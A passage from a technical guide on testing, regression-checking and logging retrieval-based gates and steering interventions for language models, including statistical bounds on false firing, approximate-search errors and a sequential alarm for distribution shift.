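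Suppose a tester runs 300 unrelated prompts and the system doesn't intervene on any of them. If the true rate of wrong firing is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, assuming independent trials. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0099. The test therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate of wrong firing, so the system could still fire wrongly on up to about 10,000 of a million unrelated requests.

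For larger tests with no errors, the upper bound is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. About 30,000 trials without an error are needed to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single wrong firing in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester makes 300 prompts from ten templates, and prompts from the same template get nearly the same result, the test is closer to ten trials, for which the upper bound is 26%. Repeated replies cause a similar problem. Jumle generated five replies to each of 50 unrelated prompts. The gate reads only the user's text, so the extra replies help measure the effect of a steering vector but provide little evidence of how often the gate would open on new prompts.

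Testing only the lookup makes a large sample practical, because the system doesn't have to generate replies. It can encode past requests, search the store and record whether the gate would open. People can then examine the cases in which it would. The sample should come from real traffic, because random requests from a public dataset may be too unlike the stored entries to come close to opening the gate.

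### Retesting after a change

After every change to a lookup system, testers should rerun a fixed set of inputs with known correct entries and outcomes. They should add each failure found in use to this set, along with a reworded version and a similar request that needs different treatment. They should compare results input by input, because overall accuracy stays the same if a change fixes 40 inputs and breaks 40 others.

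Adding an entry can change how the system handles seemingly unrelated inputs. In kNNGuard, a new example changes the mean and spread used to rescale every key. In GRACE, a new correction can shrink the radius of an old one. Even in a simple vote, a new entry can push another out of the k nearest. Testing only the request that prompted the change would miss these effects.

Changing the encoder requires a new threshold and new keys for the whole store, since vectors from different encoders aren't comparable. If the keys come from activations, changing the system prompt or the model version can require the same changes. It also helps to check that unchanged parts still give their old results. Balachandran reproduced an earlier audit's baseline scores to within 0.0001, which made a programming error an unlikely explanation for the strange result on memos.

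The search index can introduce errors even when the encoder and entries stay the same. Exact search compares a query with every key, while approximate search saves time by checking only some of them. Suppose an index puts keys at 1 and 4 in a group centred on 2.5, and keys at 5.5 and 6.5 in a group centred on 6. A query at 4.4 is closer to the second centre, so an index that searches only one group returns the key at 5.5, which is 1.1 away, and misses the key at 4, which is 0.4 away. If the system has a gate with a radius of 1, the key at 5.5 falls outside it and the result is a missed firing. If it has no gate, it uses the wrong entry.

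Sun and colleagues used exact search, so their results don't include errors from approximate search. An index that finds the true nearest entry 99% of the time returns a different one in about 10,000 lookups per million. Many of these mistakes may be harmless because the other entry has the same label, but they can also cluster in one topic. Testers can run a sample of queries through both exact and approximate search, then compare the entries returned, the gate's decisions and the final results. They should repeat this after rebuilding the index or changing how many groups it searches.

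### What to log in use

Useful logs contain enough information to repeat a lookup after the store has changed. For each lookup, the system can record:

- the versions of the encoder, store and index, and the search settings
- the identities, labels and distances of the k nearest entries
- the gap between the best entry and the best one with a different intervention
- the threshold and whether the gate opened
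- the intervention and its strength
- the outcome, including any complaint or human correction

If a steering system searches repeatedly, operators should record each search, because an early mistake can affect later searches. They should also review a random sample of requests on which the gate stayed closed. If they examine only interventions and complaints, they will find wrong interventions much more easily than missed ones.

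Such logs can contain sensitive requests, so access and storage time need limits. Deleting the text may not be enough. Jumle points out that steering memories raise the usual questions about consent, inspection and deletion, which are harder to address because people can't read a stored vector.

Logs can also reveal some kinds of distribution shift as they happen. Li, Wang and colleagues keep a running score that starts at 1 and changes with each request. If $b$ is the highest rejection rate expected on familiar requests and $p_1$ is a higher rate chosen in advance, they multiply the score by

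$$\frac{p_1}{b}\ \text{after a rejection},\qquad \frac{1-p_1}{1-b}\ \text{after an acceptance}.$$

With $b$ at 6% and $p_1$ at 30%, a rejection multiplies the score by 5 and an acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74. An operator could raise an alarm when the score reaches 100. If the chance of rejection never exceeds 6%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the operator checks after every request. If the rejection rate rises to 30%, the alarm typically comes after about 17 requests. $b$ needs some margin, because a threshold set from a small calibration sample may reject more than 6% of familiar requests even without a shift.

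This alarm goes off only when rejections become more frequent. If a change in wording moves requests closer to the wrong entries, the system may reject fewer requests while making more mistakes, and only checking the outcomes would reveal the problem.
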